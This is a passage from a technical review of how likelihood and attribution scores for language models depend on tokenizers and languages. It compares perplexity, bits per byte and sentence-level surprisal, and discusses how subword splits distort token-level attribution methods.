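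Perplexity can mislead even within one language if the models have different tokenizers. Pulipaka (2026), in *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages*, trained one small model for each of four southern Indian languages and a fifth for all four together. On the Telugu test text, the joint model had better perplexity than the Telugu-only model (39.7 against 42.3) but worse bits per byte (0.409 against 0.373). Tamil showed the same reversal. Together, the Telugu scores imply that the joint tokenizer split the text into about 12 percent more tokens, enough to make the less accurate model look better.

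Bits per byte ranks the models correctly here because both are scored on the same text, and dividing both totals by the same number of bytes doesn't change which is lower. (The joint model's training failed partway through, and its scores come from a checkpoint saved after about a third of the planned training, so its higher total is not evidence against multilingual models in general.) The comparison becomes unreliable when the two scores come from different languages, because the texts then differ in their number of bytes.

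### Scoring translations of the same text

Comparing totals on translations predates today's large models. In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) trained models that predicted one character at a time on European Parliament debates in 21 languages. They argued against bits per character because it depends on spelling. For example, the Czech word *puč* is spelled *Putsch* in German. If each word takes 12 bits to encode, the Czech word takes 4 bits per character and the German one 2, only because German spelling uses four letters for a sound that Czech spelling represents with one.

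They instead divided the total surprisal of each translation by the number of characters in the English version. This score, bits per English character, ranks languages in the same order as total surprisal because the denominator is the same for every language. French looked easier than English in ordinary bits per character (0.78 against 0.85) because the French text was longer, but it was harder in bits per English character (0.92 against 0.85).

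Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis introduced in 2024, turns the same totals into a ratio:

$$\text{information parity} = \frac{S_{\text{English}}}{S_{\text{translation}}}$$

A value of 1 means that both versions have the same total, and a lower value means that the translation has the higher total. The ratio can rise just because a model gets worse at English. Suppose further training in Finnish leaves the Finnish total at 60 bits but damages the model's English, raising the English total from 60 to 90. Information parity then rises from 1 to 1.5, although the model is no better at Finnish. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), a study of adapting models to single languages, avoids this by taking the English total from one fixed English model.

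Comparing a model's total loss on translations of the same text removes the dependence on length, but it does not explain why the loss is higher in some languages. Cotterell and colleagues found that loss tended to be higher in languages with more word endings (rank correlation 0.59), and that this relation disappeared when they replaced every word with its dictionary form. They could not tell whether the endings carried extra information or the models failed to predict endings that were predictable.

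A year later, several of the same researchers failed to reproduce the result. In *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) used better-tuned models on the same 21 languages and found a rank correlation of about 0.1. Finnish, which has a large number of word endings, was much easier to model than before. At least part of the earlier gap therefore came from the models.

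The 2019 study also compared models that read characters with models that read tokens made by byte-pair encoding. German was the hardest language for both, but the ranking of almost all the others differed. A total is not divided by the number of tokens, but tokenization still affects it because the choice of tokens changes what a model learns.

### The disagreement over units

Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, review research on why models do worse in some languages and conclude that design choices matter more than any inherent difficulty of the languages. They recommend scores per character, per byte or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) because these are more robust than perplexity. They also write that byte premiums and differences between scripts distort comparisons even after dividing by bytes.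 Their recommendation is therefore sound for comparing models with different tokenizers in one language, such as Telugu, but their caveat is a reason not to follow it when comparing Telugu with English.

*Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) raises a broader objection. A language model assigns a probability to a particular wording. Translations have the same meaning, but two wordings of one meaning need not be equally probable, even within a language. In the paper's hypothetical example, the Spanish question *Sabe jugar al ajedrez* can be translated as "Can you play chess" or "Do you know how to play chess". If the Spanish perplexity lies between those of the two English versions, the choice of translation determines which language looks easier.

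The scores also conflicted for the models that Poelman and de Lhoneux trained on United Nations documents. French had a lower average surprisal per token than English, which would make it easier to model. But French was by far the hardest of the six languages when measured in bits per English character, because the French translations were long. Poelman and de Lhoneux accept comparisons between models on the same test text, but doubt that any current score can show which language is harder to model.

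Yang and colleagues reject both positions. They argue that the contradictions come from the units, that bytes and characters are no better than tokens for comparing languages, and that sentence-level surprisal on translations is fair enough to use. They also tested their argument, whereas earlier work had mostly argued from principle.

### Fifty models trained on parallel text

A multilingual model has usually read more text in some languages than in others, so a strange ranking of languages might result from its training. Yang and colleagues therefore used 50 small models, each trained on a single language. The models covered ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish), with five vocabulary sizes for each, from 8,192 to 81,920 entries. The training texts were translations of one another, about 20 million words per language, mostly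 film subtitles.

They ranked the 50 models on FLORES with each score. Chinese came last by bits per byte and by bits per character regardless of vocabulary, because the Chinese text has the fewest bytes and characters. Rankings by perplexity and mean reciprocal rank depended mainly on vocabulary size. Models with small vocabularies did best in every language, because a smaller vocabulary splits text into more tokens and leaves fewer tokens that could outrank the correct one. Six larger models, trained on about 400 million words each in Arabic, Chinese and English, showed the same pattern.

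They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the quantity they suspected of driving it.

| Score | Suspected bias | Rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 | <0.001 |
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 | 0.008 |
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 | <0.001 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Tokens | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | Bytes | 0.14 | 0.71 |
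| Sentence-level surprisal | Characters | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | Tokens | −0.19 | 0.19 |

In all of the upper four rows, more bytes, characters or tokens for the same content went with a better score, as the formulas predict. This is strong evidence against using those scores to compare languages.

The lower three rows are much weaker evidence that sentence-level surprisal is unbiased. With ten languages, a rank correlation must have a magnitude of at least about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The measured correlation of −0.38 between sentence-level surprisal and character count is compatible with anything from about −0.8 to 0.3, so the data can't exclude a relation as strong as the one that counts against bits per character. The correlation with token count can use all 50 models, because token counts vary with the vocabulary as well as the language, but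 the five models of each language are not independent cases.

Yang and colleagues reply that ten languages were enough to find significant correlations for every other score. Those results show that ten languages are enough to detect a correlation of 0.9, but a sample that small has little chance of detecting one of 0.4.

Even a precise correlation between sentence-level surprisal and the number of characters would be hard to interpret. If surprisal did rise with length, the longer translations might contain more information, in which case the score should rise. The better argument for sentence-level surprisal is that its formula doesn't divide by a length that differs between languages. This removes one known source of error, though others may remain.

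### Two translations or four versions

To test the objection about wording, Poelman and de Lhoneux used about 2,000 English news sentences that each have four German versions. Two are independent translations, and the other two are paraphrases of these by writers who tried to change the wording as much as possible. They called a sentence consistent if all four German versions scored better than the English, or all four scored worse. Average surprisal per token gave inconsistent results for 47 percent of sentences with separate models for the two languages, and for 51 percent with a multilingual model. Bits per character and mean reciprocal rank were no more consistent.

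The problem disappeared at first when they averaged over all sentences. The four German versions had average surprisals between 6.43 and 6.64 per token, all below the English 6.91. Then they re-sorted the German sentences, putting the lowest-surprisal version of every sentence in one set and the highest-surprisal version in another. The averages of the sorted sets ranged from 5.89 to 7.23, with English in between. Whether a researcher finds German easier or harder than English can therefore depend on which set they test.

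No translator would produce either set, though. Picking the lowest-scoring of four versions 2,000 times selects on the quantity being measured. The sorted sets show how far wording could move the result at the extreme, while the four versions that people wrote all gave the same order. The 47 percent figure matters more in practice, because it means that a single sentence is almost no evidence of which language a model handles better.

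The test also left out sentence-level surprisal. Poelman and de Lhoneux's "negative log-likelihood" in this experiment is an average per token, so their result does not directly apply to totals. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with totals included, but used only the two translations and the lowest- and highest-scoring sets built from them. English had lower sentence-level surprisal than all four German sets. By perplexity and mean reciprocal rank, the order of the two languages depended on the translation, especially with vocabularies of about 33,000 entries or more. Bits per byte and bits per character were as consistent as the totals but ranked the languages differently, so consistency alone is not enough to establish that a score is right.

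Leaving out the paraphrases made this test easier to pass. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of two independent draws averages 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of four averages 1.03 below. Paraphrases also vary more than translations do. Yang and colleagues concede that with paraphrases, the lowest-scoring German set might have scored lower than the English. They defend the omission by arguing that paraphrases often differ in meaning. "Can you play chess", for instance, may be about whether a board is at hand. That is reasonable, but translators choose between such phrasings too.

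Yang and colleagues expect the effect of wording to average out over many sentences. They drew 15 random samples at each of several sizes. The order of English and German varied between samples of up to 100 sentences but was stable from about 500. Other language pairs with a smaller gap would need more sentences, roughly four times as many for a gap half as large.

More sentences also don't help against a translator's habits, which affect the whole text. The Bible study by Mielke and colleagues shows how large that effect can be. They modelled the surprisal $y_{ij}$ of verse $i$ in translation $j$ as

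$$y_{ij} = n_i \cdot e^{d_j} \cdot e^{\varepsilon_{ij}}$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of information in the verse, $d_j$ the difficulty of the translation and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ random variation. Because $d_j$ is an exponent, a difference of 0.05 means about 5 percent more bits. For models that read byte-pair tokens, the standard deviation of $d_j$ was 0.076 across 106 Bibles in 62 languages, and about 0.05 among the 11 German Bibles alone. The Bibles shared nearly 26,000 verses, so this was not a shortage of text. Four English translations of more recent material differed much less, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the style of Bible translations is unusually varied. Still, a gap of a few percent between two languages, each represented by one translation, could come from the translators.

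### BLOOM and the expected ranking

Yang and colleagues also tested nine existing multilingual models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The clearest case is BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, whose training data is well documented. By their table, the data was 31.3 percent English, 18.3 percent Chinese, less than 1 percent Arabic and 0 percent Russian. They expected the model to do best in the language with the most data and worst in the one with the least.

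In both the 1.1-billion and the 7.1-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM, Russian ranked first by perplexity. Chinese ranked last by bits per byte and bits per character, despite having the second-largest share of the data. Only sentence-level surprisal gave the expected order.

The result for Russian is convincing because it hardly depends on the assumption that more data makes a better model. Whatever else affects quality, a model should not be best at a language that was practically absent from its training. Ranking Chinese below Arabic and Russian is nearly as hard to defend. The right order for the remaining languages is less certain. Quality also depends on how clean the text is and how much a model can transfer from related languages, so the expected order may be wrong for some models. Also, four languages can be ordered in only 24 ways, so producing the correct order once is a weak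 test.

English also had the largest share in BLOOM and in the other two models with documented data, mGPT and XGLM. A score that always favoured English would therefore correctly rank the language with the most training data first in all three. Sentence-level surprisal favoured English in the German test, where the two languages had equal amounts of training text. German itself may be harder for these models, or the German translations may carry more information. A stronger test would use models trained mostly on another language, with translations in both directions.

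Rankings by sentence-level surprisal also varied more between test sets than the other rankings did. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a score that reflects what the model has learned should change with the content, while byte counts and vocabulary sizes keep the other rankings artificially stable. They may be right, but random noise would also make the rankings vary. If Polish ranks ahead of Finnish on news but behind it on subtitles, a researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether the content or noise caused the change.

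### Differences in what the languages express

Sentence-level surprisal is equal for two equally good models only if the two texts contain the same amount of information. Mielke and colleagues state this condition, noting that translators sometimes add or remove information and that grammar may force them to. English nearly always marks whether a noun is singular or plural. Some other languages leave that open but require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying, for example whether they saw it or heard about it. If such a marker has two forms that are equally likely given the context, it adds one bit to the sentence's surprisal even for a perfect model. The translation in the earlier example would then have a surprisal of 61 bits without the model being any worse.

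Yang and colleagues accept that sentence-level surprisal may combine how well a model has learned a language with how much information a sentence in that language carries. They regard this as a limit on all comparisons between languages, and as less of a problem than a score that depends on the encoding. That seems the right choice among the five scores. But equal totals don't prove equal skill, because a better model of one language may be predicting a translation that contains more information.

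Translated text may also differ from text originally written in the language. Mielke and colleagues first found original sentences about 2.7 percent harder to predict than translated ones, but their models were trained mostly on translations. When they trained on equal amounts of both, the difference almost disappeared. In many languages, ordinary web text is mostly original, so a model trained on it might predict translations less well. On a test set written in English and then translated, that would raise the total for every language except English.

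Checking whether two texts carry the same content is difficult to automate. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same are the language models under evaluation. They also note that a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so evaluators often cut long documents into separate windows, which leaves the first tokens of each window with little context. This favours models with longer windows. It should also penalise languages that need many tokens, since at a premium of 3 each window holds a third as much content. Totals over whole documents can therefore still depend on the number of tokens, a problem that scoring single sentences avoids.

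Some questions don't require the texts to have equal information content. Suppose a researcher disables part of a model to see which language suffers more, and total surprisal rises from 60 to 72 bits in both languages of the example. Sentence-level surprisal, bits per byte and bits per character all rise by 20 percent in each language, because the text and its length stay the same. Perplexity rises by 52 percent in English, from 8 to 12.1, but by only 15 percent in the other language, from 2 to 2.3, so the damage would seem to fall mainly on English.

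## Whether any likelihood score can be neutral between tokenizers

Researchers usually compare models with different tokenizers in bits per byte. The number of bytes depends only on the text, so many of them call the score tokenizer-agnostic, as Meister does in *TokEval*. Within one language it does avoid the main fault of perplexity, and it ranked Pulipaka's Telugu models correctly where perplexity did not. But Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argue that bits per byte still favours some tokenizers over others. They write the score as a product, here for a text with total surprisal $S$, $n$ tokens and $b$ bytes:

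$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{S}{b} = \frac{n}{b} \times \frac{S}{n}$$

The first factor is tokens per byte and the second is bits per token. The choice of tokenizer can't change $b$, but it can still change the score because $S$ is a sum over tokens.

### Scoring models that have learned nothing

Before training, a model gives nearly the same probability to every entry in its vocabulary. With $V$ entries, each token then costs $\log_2 V$ bits, whatever the text:

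$$\text{bits per byte, untrained} = \frac{n}{b} \times \log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer tokens but raises an untrained model's loss on each token. If the two effects cancelled, all untrained models would get the same score. To test this, Schaeffer and Koyejo trained a byte-pair tokenizer on each of six kinds of text, using 10 gigabytes of each. They then computed an untrained model's score on other text of the same kind for every vocabulary size up to about a million entries (262,144 for Hindi).

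| Text | Vocabulary with the lowest score | Bits per byte there | Bits per byte at the largest vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| Program code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | none found | – | 3.21 |

Two untrained English models can thus differ by 0.69 bits per byte. The way the tokenizer builds its vocabulary also affects the score. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding that lets merges cross spaces, scored 0.88 bits per byte better than the ordinary version with a vocabulary of 200,000, again without any training.

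The low figure for Hindi probably comes from GPT-2's pre-tokenization rule, which the experiment used. The rule splits Hindi words at vowel signs, so there is soon nothing left to merge. Dividing the Hindi scores by $\log_2 V$ gives 0.287 tokens per byte with 504 entries and 0.251 with 262,144. A vocabulary 520 times as large reduces the number of tokens by only 13 percent, while each token takes 18 bits instead of 9. Chinese has no spaces, so the same rule lets merges join whole phrases, which may be why no minimum appeared. The best vocabulary size for an untrained model therefore depends more on the tokenizer's design than on the language.

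Accuracy does not show this preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, an untrained model that answers with a letter scored 22.95 percent at all 81 vocabulary sizes tested, while bits per byte for the correct letter ranged from 4.34 to 10.00. Accuracy depends only on how the options rank against one another, and $\log_2 V$ is the same for all of them.

### Three properties that conflict

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that the problem is not specific to bits per byte. They list three properties that a fair score should have:

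- **Only the truth scores best.** With the tokenizer fixed, a model that gives every text its true probability gets a better expected score than any model with different predictions.
- **Same predictions, same score.** If two models assign equal probabilities to every text, their scores are equal too, even when their tokenizers cut the text differently.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

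The theorem covers any two tokenizers that preserve the text exactly. If the untrained models for the two make different predictions, no score has all three properties.

Suppose every text consists of two letters, each *a* or *b*. One tokenizer has only the tokens *a* and *b*, and its untrained model gives each of the four possible texts a probability of 1/4. A second tokenizer also has the token *ab*. Its untrained model gives each token a probability of 1/3, so the text *ab* gets 1/3 and the other three texts get 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 each. These four probabilities add up to only 2/3, because the model also gives probability to sequences that the tokenizer never produces for a two-letter text, such as *a* followed by *b*. Dividing each by 2/3 makes them add up to 1.

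| Text | Untrained, vocabulary *a*, *b* | Untrained, vocabulary *a*, *b*, *ab* |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| *aa*, *ba*, *bb* | 1/4 each | 1/6 each |

Now suppose that all four texts are in fact equally common, so the first untrained model happens to have the true probabilities. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Build another model on the first tokenizer that copies the second column. It starts with *a* two thirds of the time, follows *a* with *b* three quarters of the time, and follows *b* with either letter equally often.
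2. By the first property, this copy scores worse than the first untrained model, which has the true probabilities.
3. By the second property, the copy gets the same score as the second untrained model, since their predictions are identical.

The second untrained model therefore scores worse than the first, averaging about 2.19 bits per text compared with 2. This violates the third property.

The general proof has the same steps. It assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities, which a network of limited size may not be able to do. The theorem also does not apply to some tokenizers. If a tokenizer cuts text into blocks of $k$ bytes, it needs $256^k$ entries, each block takes $8k$ bits, and the untrained score is 8 bits per byte for every $k$. Byte-pair encoding, by contrast, builds its vocabulary from frequent strings, so common text gets a higher probability before the model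 has learned anything.

### What each score gives up

| Score | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | yes | no | only if vocabularies are the same size |
| Bits per byte | yes | yes | no |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained score | yes | no | yes |
| Unigram-normalised loss | yes | no | yes, if "untrained" means knowing only token frequencies |

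The last score in the table, unigram-normalised loss, is a model's average surprisal per token minus that of a model that predicts each token from its frequency alone. Tao and colleagues used it in 2024 to choose vocabulary sizes, and supported it with a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. When Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalysed the data, they found that the correlation came from pooling small and large models. It fell to 0.057 once they removed the average difference between model sizes. Bits per character was also best at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 entries, for every model size, while unigram-normalised loss was best somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

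A score can have the second and third properties only if it gives some different predictions the same value, so it cannot also have the first. Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that choosing a score means choosing which question to answer. Bits per byte shows which combination of tokenizer and model encodes a text in fewer bits. Subtracting the untrained model's score shows how far training has moved a model from its own starting point.

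### The same test on translations

Untrained models also don't tie on sentence-level surprisal, because on a fixed text it is the same total loss used in bits per byte, without the division by the number of bytes. This is an inference from Schaeffer and Koyejo's argument, not one of their results.

In the earlier example, the English sentence has 20 tokens and its translation has 60. If one untrained model with a vocabulary of 65,536 processes both, every token has a loss of 16 bits.

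| Untrained model | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 60 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | 320 bits | 960 bits |
| Bits per byte | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Bits per character | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Surprisal per token | 16 bits | 16 bits |

The untrained model's sentence-level surprisal is three times as high for the translation, a ratio exactly equal to the token premium. Only the per-token score is the same for both languages, yet that score made GPT-2 look better at Russian than at English. Passing the untrained-model test is therefore not enough to make a score fair.

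The theorem's arithmetic extends to translations, but the theorem doesn't. It concerns one text split by two tokenizers, whereas an English sentence and its translation are different texts, so there is no obvious sense in which two models could make the "same predictions" about them.

That is still enough to qualify the claim by Yang and colleagues, in *Apples to Apples?*, that any remaining bias in sentence-level surprisal reflects the complexity of the languages and not engineering choices. In the untrained model, the whole gap of 640 bits comes from the tokenizer. Training can close the gap, because once a model has learned a word, the first token makes the rest easy to predict, so the extra tokens add almost no surprisal. A model that has seen little Khmer may have closed only part of it. The tokenizer's share of the gap could then be largest in the languages the model has learned least,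 which are often the ones with no other benchmark.

### Whether untrained models should tie

The case for requiring a tie is that a score meant to show how much models have learned should not differ between models that have learned nothing.

However, researchers compare trained models, and much of the gap between untrained models evidently disappears in training. Before training, SuperBPE and ordinary byte-pair encoding differ by 0.88 bits per byte. In one large set of trained *TokEval* models, all but one of the tokenizers had a total score of at most 0.749 bits per byte on held-out text, so any two of those scores differ by less than the untrained gap. The untrained-model test proves that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, but it doesn't measure how much the tokenizer contributes to the difference between two trained models' scores.

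The tokenizer still has some effect after training, and that effect varies by language. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) report that the best compression rate for a trained model, measured in bytes per token, correlates with a language's byte premium. Languages that need more bytes for the same content do better with longer tokens. A tokenizer with the same number of bytes per token in English and Russian would therefore probably suit one language better than the other.

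Subtracting the untrained score would restore the tie, but it gives strange results across languages. GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary entries, so before training each token scores about 15.6 bits. An English sentence of roughly 25 tokens would score about 400 bits, and its Russian translation, with 110 tokens, about 1,700. After training, the totals were 143 and 359. By this measure GPT-2 improved by about 250 bits in English and over 1,300 in Russian, although it did no better than chance on Russian grammar. Much of the Russian improvement presumably came from learning which bytes can follow one another in Cyrillic text.

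Requiring a tie is therefore reasonable for measuring how far training moved a model from its starting point. It is a poor requirement for measuring how well a finished system predicts Russian, because the tokenizer is part of that system. Sentence-level surprisal is still the better choice for that purpose, but a gap between two languages then reflects both the tokenizer and the model.

### The cost of an answer

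Even a fair measure of how well a model predicts text might say little about its answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the surprisal of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question into three terms. Let $F$ be the event that the model gives one of the offered options, $c$ the correct option and $y$ the exact wording that the test expects. All probabilities are conditional on the question:

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(y)} = \underbrace{\log_2 \frac{1}{P(F)}}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{\log_2 \frac{1}{P(c \mid F)}}_{\text{decision}} + \underbrace{\log_2 \frac{1}{P(y \mid c, F)}}_{\text{rendering}}$$

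Suppose a model gives one of the options with probability 1/8. When it does, it picks the right one half of the time, and when it picks the right one, it uses the expected wording half of the time. The three terms are then 3, 1 and 1 bits, 5 in total. With another tokenizer, the probability of giving one of the options might rise to 1/2. The total would fall to 3 bits although the model is no better at choosing between the options. Accuracy would stay the same because it depends only on the decision term.

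The team then measured which term changes in trained models, using 49 models from *TokSuite* and *TokEval*, two sets in which the tokenizer varies. They scored each model on four benchmarks, once on the letter of the answer and once on its text. Each option had a single wording, so the rendering term was zero. In all 16 combinations of model set, benchmark and scoring method, the format term accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers than the decision term did. When the models were scored on the text of the answer, each extra bit in the total was associated with 0.03 to 0.46 extra bits in the decision term.

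The results for answer letters are less informative because every model was guessing. Among the answer texts, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, is a clear exception. There, the total surprisal of the correct answer predicted accuracy well across the 24 *TokEval* tokenizers (rank correlation −0.81), though the decision term did better (−0.94). On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the total predicted accuracy much less well than the decision term (−0.37 against −0.89).

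### Correlations with task scores

A larger comparison covers 85 tokenizers from Meister's released models, which all have 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order. For each benchmark, Schaeffer and Koyejo computed bits per byte on the questions with their reference answers and correlated it with the task score. If bits per byte is a useful measure, the correlation should be strongly negative, since a lower value is better.

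| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation | Largest correlation that noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English grammar | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | programming | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | programming | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The last column allows for how much results vary when the same model is retrained. All four correlations are less than half the maximum possible given this noise, so noise alone does not explain why they are weak. Even on GSM8K, bits per byte accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in scores.

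These models, however, differ only in their tokenizers and in what follows from that, such as the number of parameters, so their quality varies little. The weak correlations are good evidence against using bits per byte to choose between similar tokenizers. They don't show that bits per byte would fail to distinguish a model that performs well in Telugu from one that doesn't, and all four benchmarks test only English.

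Limisiewicz objected that bits per byte should be measured on held-out text from the training mixture, where he considers it a good early signal but not a perfect predictor. Measured that way, its rank correlation with GSM8K was −0.65, close to the limit set by noise, but the correlation was only −0.26 for HumanEval, −0.16 for MBPP and +0.11 for BLiMP. On multilingual text, lower bits per byte went with lower scores on BLiMP and MBPP. Bits per byte is therefore a useful signal for mathematics in these models, but its usefulness depends heavily on the choice of text and task.

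*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports that models that read single bytes, with about a billion parameters, scored better on bits per byte than a comparable token-based model but worse on benchmarks. Some of the byte-level models were also trained to imitate another model, so the tokenizer was not the only difference.

### Languages missing from the training data

The tokenizer's effect can reverse for languages absent from training. Meister trained models on 31 languages with a range of tokenizers and tested them on translated sentences in 215. Within the 31 training languages, tokenizers that split a language more finely gave worse bits per byte. But averaged over all 215 languages, bits per byte were better for tokenizers with higher fertility in the training languages (rank correlation −0.57).

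Changing the tokenizer's training text had a similar effect. When Meister cut the number of languages in that text from 31 to 6, the average score over all 215 languages improved by 0.023 bits per byte. Training the tokenizer on half English and half program code improved the average by 0.015. Both changes left the tokenizer with fewer vocabulary entries suited to the world's languages.

Meister's explanation is that a narrow vocabulary splits an unfamiliar language into single bytes or other short, common pieces, so the model spreads its probability widely over what could come next. A broader vocabulary produces longer pieces that also occur in languages the model has learned, so the model gives high probability to continuations from those languages. These predictions are often wrong, and such confident errors produce very high surprisal.

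The correlation is not very secure, since it weakened to −0.37 and lost significance when Meister measured fertility on web text. The experiments that changed the tokenizer's training text are better evidence, though the effects were small. They suggest that for unseen languages, bits per byte mainly measures how well a model handles byte fragments. Sentence-level surprisal has the same weakness, because it ranks models in the same order as bits per byte on a fixed text. If one model has lower total surprisal than another in a language neither has learned, its predictions may only be less confident.

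## Attribution scores when one word is several tokens

Attribution methods give every input token a score to try to show which parts of the input led to a model's output, such as which words in a film review made the model call it negative. A likelihood score can be summed over a whole sentence, but an attribution has to locate the evidence within the sentence, so it depends more directly on where the tokenizer splits the text. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, a survey by Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025), found that most researchers apply these methods to other languages without adapting them.

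### How the methods score a token

A model uses attention to pass information from one token position to another. Each position assigns weights to the tokens it draws on, and the weights add up to 1. The simplest attribution method uses these weights as scores. The weights are easy to obtain, but a token with a large weight may have little effect on the output.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed very slightly. A common version multiplies this rate of change by the numbers themselves, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input's score is also zero, even though the output depends entirely on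 that input.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For text, the baseline is usually a vector of zeros for every token. The score of input number $i$ for an output $F$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. This holds in general, a property called completeness:

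$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Two tests from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, have become standard. Both start from a rationale, the set of tokens with the highest scores. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to its original answer, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without the rationale})$$

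$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{rationale only})$$

Suppose a model calls a review negative with a probability of 0.9. The probability falls to 0.4 when the rationale is removed, and to 0.8 when only the rationale is kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.5, so the prediction relied on those tokens. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.1, so the tokens were nearly enough by themselves. Later studies often reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both tests.

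Removing tokens leaves a text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the probability may fall because the input is strange and not because evidence is missing. Splitting words into several tokens probably makes this worse. Multilingual BERT splits the Spanish word *defectos* ("defects") into *def*, *ecto* and *s*. If the test removes only the first token, it leaves *ectos*, which is not a word.

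### One word worth 0.6

Suppose the word *dreadful* contributes 0.6 to a model's sentiment score for a review and the word *slow* contributes 0.2. In English each word is one token, so *dreadful* ranks first when tokens are ranked by contribution. In another language, the tokenizer splits the word for "dreadful" into four tokens that contribute 0.15 each, but keeps the word for "slow" whole. The word for "slow" then ranks first, although both words contribute as much in total as they did in English.

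The usual remedy is to combine the token scores into one word score by taking their sum, mean or maximum. Which of these recovers the 0.6 depends on how the attribution method assigned the word's effect to its tokens.

| What the method does | Scores of the four tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the effect | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Repeats the effect | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
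| Gives tokens opposite signs | 0.8, −0.2, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

Integrated gradients divide the change in the output among the input tokens, so the sum of the scores for a word's tokens is that word's share of the change. SHAP, a method that estimates each token's average effect as tokens are added in different orders, also produces additive scores, and *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums them for this reason. The scores of *DePass* (2025), a newer method that splits the model's computation by source token, also add up to the output.

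Occlusion, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the model's output, can count the same effect more than once. If a word with a score of 0.6 is split into four tokens, and removing any one of them makes the word unreadable, each token gets the full 0.6. Summing the token scores would then count the word four times.

Many researchers average the token scores instead. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) takes the mean over each word's tokens and argues that this makes word importance independent of tokenization. But when scores divide a word's effect among its tokens, averaging makes the word's importance depend on how many tokens it has. The mean for *dreadful* is 0.6 in English and 0.15 in the translation, so "slow" still ranks first there.

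The signs of the scores matter because parts of a word can have opposing effects. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024), a study of words such as *unhappy*, reports that negative prefixes and suffixes flip sentiment. In Turkish, where suffixes can carry negation, *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) found that stems supplied the broad meaning while suffixes shifted the decision. Summing the scores gives the word's net effect, while taking the maximum keeps only the score of the most positive part. Any single score hides the opposing effects within the word.

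Summing token scores also sums their errors. If each token's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the error is 0.10 for a four-token sum and 0.025 for the mean. The maximum is biased upwards because the largest of four such errors averages about 0.05, even for a word with no effect.

Errors don't cancel in scores that can't be negative, such as attention weights. If every irrelevant token gets 0.05, an irrelevant four-token word gets a total of 0.20 and ties with "slow". Summing attention weights therefore favours words split into many tokens, while averaging additive scores penalises them.

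### Why summing is not a complete correction

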